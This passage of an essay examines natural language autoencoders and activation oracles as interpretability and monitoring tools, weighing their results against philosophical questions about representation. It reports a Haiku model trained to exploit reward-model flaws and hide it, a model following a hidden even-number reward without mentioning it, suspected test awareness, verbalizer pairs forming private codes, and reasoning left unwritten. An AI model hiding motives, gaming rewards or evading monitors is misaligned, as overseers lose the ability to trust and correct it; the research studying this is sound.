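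Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or to have any semantic relation to the activations. A string of nonsense would score as well as a sentence if the reconstructor could turn it back into **h**. The verbalizer writes in English because of how it was first trained. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many passages, with instructions to focus on what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". The verbalizer and the reconstructor were both trained on these summaries, and a penalty later kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it had learned. The verbalizer is also prompted to describe the "semantic content" of the activations. So the researchers never had to define "represents", but they relied on a model that could already use such words.

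The texts proved useful in safety tests. Researchers worry that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. To get such figures, the researchers sampled explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if a grading model found test awareness in any of them. On seven evaluations, they counted more than 5% of the responses even though the model never said it suspected a test. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and mostly fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

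The second application was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from fabricated documents that reward models rate such recipes higher. AI agents then investigated the model without access to its training data. They found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

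The game also gives Mace and Roskies some support, because the researchers decided which activations to read based on what they expected those activations to represent. They chose the layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained autoencoders on a later layer, the texts mentioned individual quirks but not the reward models.

### Invented details and private codes

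The explanations are often wrong about the text the model is reading. In one case, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for their themes and checking them by other methods. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly indicated that the passage was giving a real name, but made up "Kristopher Ellis" and other details.

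Yet the same explanations carry a lot of information. A language model given only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for the Claude models.

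Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbalizer's explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. If the verbalizer were passing information in a hidden code, these changes should have spoiled the reconstruction. The result is therefore good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text, at least in broad outline.

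Successful reconstruction doesn't show that the reconstructor relies on each claim in an explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a test of this on explanations from the autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements detectably changed the reconstruction. This is probably an underestimate, because the test is not very sensitive. But the reconstruction held up when the explanations were paraphrased and failed when Dingeto masked their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

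Dingeto then built small autoencoders for artificial stories whose facts were all known. In every run with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on words that were false of the story. For example, the verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "lamp" as a sign of a key. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer, the share of coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

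In the imaginary code, "lamp" is false of the story by the rules of English. But between these two networks the word has the role that "key" has for us, so Sellars could classify it as a ·key· and call the sentence true. The error is equally low on both readings, so it can't show which one is right.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related complaint about claims that go beyond the input. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If we replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harms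 reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who independently invented much the same method. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation from a thousand candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show mostly that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good".

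Šekrst and Geld apply the same criticism to test awareness. The experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that tracked artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would have responded to the same changes. One of the excerpts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which fits the benchmark-format explanation. They also counted two of fifty ordinary coding conversations as showing awareness, both because the user was designing an evaluation. A model helping to design a test should represent tests without believing it is taking one.

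### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also reads activations and writes English, but it answers a question, such as "What is the secret word?" It is also trained differently. According to Anthropic, researchers took activations from conversations in which the target model had been told, for example, to act like a pirate. Another model, which could see the instruction, answered questions about how the target would behave, and the oracle learned to give the same answers from the activations alone. Oracles also learned to classify texts and to predict the words before or after a given point. They matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had trained only on activations from the model before researchers gave it its secret.

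An oracle's objective therefore uses correct answers in English, which somebody had to supply, whereas an autoencoder's objective compares lists of numbers. This makes the oracle easier to score but its answers harder to interpret. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has registered several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle may combine the clues itself and report "Irish", which would be wrong about the model's state even though the user is Irish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that unprompted explanations are better evidence in such cases, because a question gives the oracle something to base a guess on. They also found that small changes in a question's wording shifted an oracle's scores by up to ten points.

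Methods that read activations matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that more thinking will go unwritten, and therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

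### One finding in three vocabularies

In one of the autoencoder experiments, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number. When the user asked for a random odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. It never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's texts did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in these texts, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and averaged the differences between the results. When they added a multiple of this average to the activations at the end of the line of code, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect.

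Here is the finding with representational vocabulary, as a numerical description and as an object description:

- The model believed that even numbers earn a reward, and this is why it gave one.
- On this sequence of token identifiers, the network gives most of the probability to identifiers from list *E*. If we add a multiple of Δ to the activations at a certain layer and position, much of the probability moves to identifiers from list *O*.
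- The text in front of the network contains a line of code that would add 0.2 to a total if somebody ran it on an even number, and a sentence that gets an odd number out of most people. The network prints an even number. After researchers add a multiple of Δ, it prints odd numbers more often.

The numerical description is the most exact. Someone with the weights could use it to calculate the effect of any multiple of Δ on this prompt. But it no longer applies if we replace the code with a Spanish sentence about a bonus for even numbers, because the token identifiers are different. We could run the network again, but we would learn Δ's effect on only one prompt at a time.

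The object description also applies to any code that would do the same thing when run, in any programming language. To cover the Spanish sentence, it would have to include how people who know Spanish behave after seeing it, and it would soon become very long. The claim about belief already covers both cases in a few words.

It also covers more than anyone has tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output, and all of these would respond to Δ in the same way. Further experiments could distinguish them. If the state is a belief about rewards, adding Δ should also change the model's advice to someone else on which number to pick. If it is only a disposition to print even numbers, the advice might stay the same, but the model might miscount sheep. A reductionist can describe each of these patterns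 in causal terms. "Belief" is a short name for one of them, and researchers who use it know which experiment to try next.

Some evidence supports the reading as a belief. In an earlier experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-finished rhyme, and the model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Δ may simply have made those words more likely, but the edit about rewards didn't put any number into the explanation. However, small details of the prompt determined whether Opus 4.6 gave even numbers at all, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface, so the claim about belief may suggest more generality than the model has.

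The versions differ most in how they treat mistakes. Suppose that nobody ever ran the code, so no answer could earn anything. Then the model's belief was false. In the object description, the network only printed an even number and no total went up. To call that a failure, we would have to add a standard, such as that training had favoured the state because it led to higher-scoring answers. That might work here, but we would need to know much more about the model's past than the experiment can show. In the numerical description, nothing counts as a mistake unless the network departs from its own arithmetic.

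Neither replacement would have helped much in finding Δ. The activations can be pushed in endlessly many directions, and the researchers found this one by changing a word in an English sentence. Someone using only the numerical description would have had no reason to try it. But the word the researchers changed was "rewarded", which any object description may use, and we can describe the whole procedure, from the edit to the final subtraction, without saying that anything represents anything. Research would suffer far more from losing words for rewards and bridges than from losing the word "represents".

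### A model that describes its own copy

All these versions use a vocabulary that people chose. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor begin as copies of the target model, they might seem to need no interpreter, as if the model were reading its own activations in its own terms.

But an untrained copy can't do this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used plain copies, the verbalizer produced nonsense, because a model doesn't normally receive activations from its middle layers as input. It had to learn to describe them from another model's summaries. The verbalizer also doesn't need to be an exact copy of the model whose activations it describes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for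 the largest one. The verbalizer's skill seems to come from what it learned about activations of this kind, rather than from privileged access to itself.

Šekrst and Geld compare it with Peter Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge. Carruthers holds that people find out what they believe by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others, and so can be wrong in the same ways. If he is right, people can't describe their own thoughts without interpretation either.

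We could try to free the verbalizer from English by leaving out the practice summaries. In early experiments without them, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. So a pair of copies can do without our language, but only by producing unreadable text that researchers would have to interpret, much as they had to interpret the activations.

English may also leave things out. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off some behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their method would find information of this kind. If it didn't, the information would still be in the numerical description, but we wouldn't know where to look.
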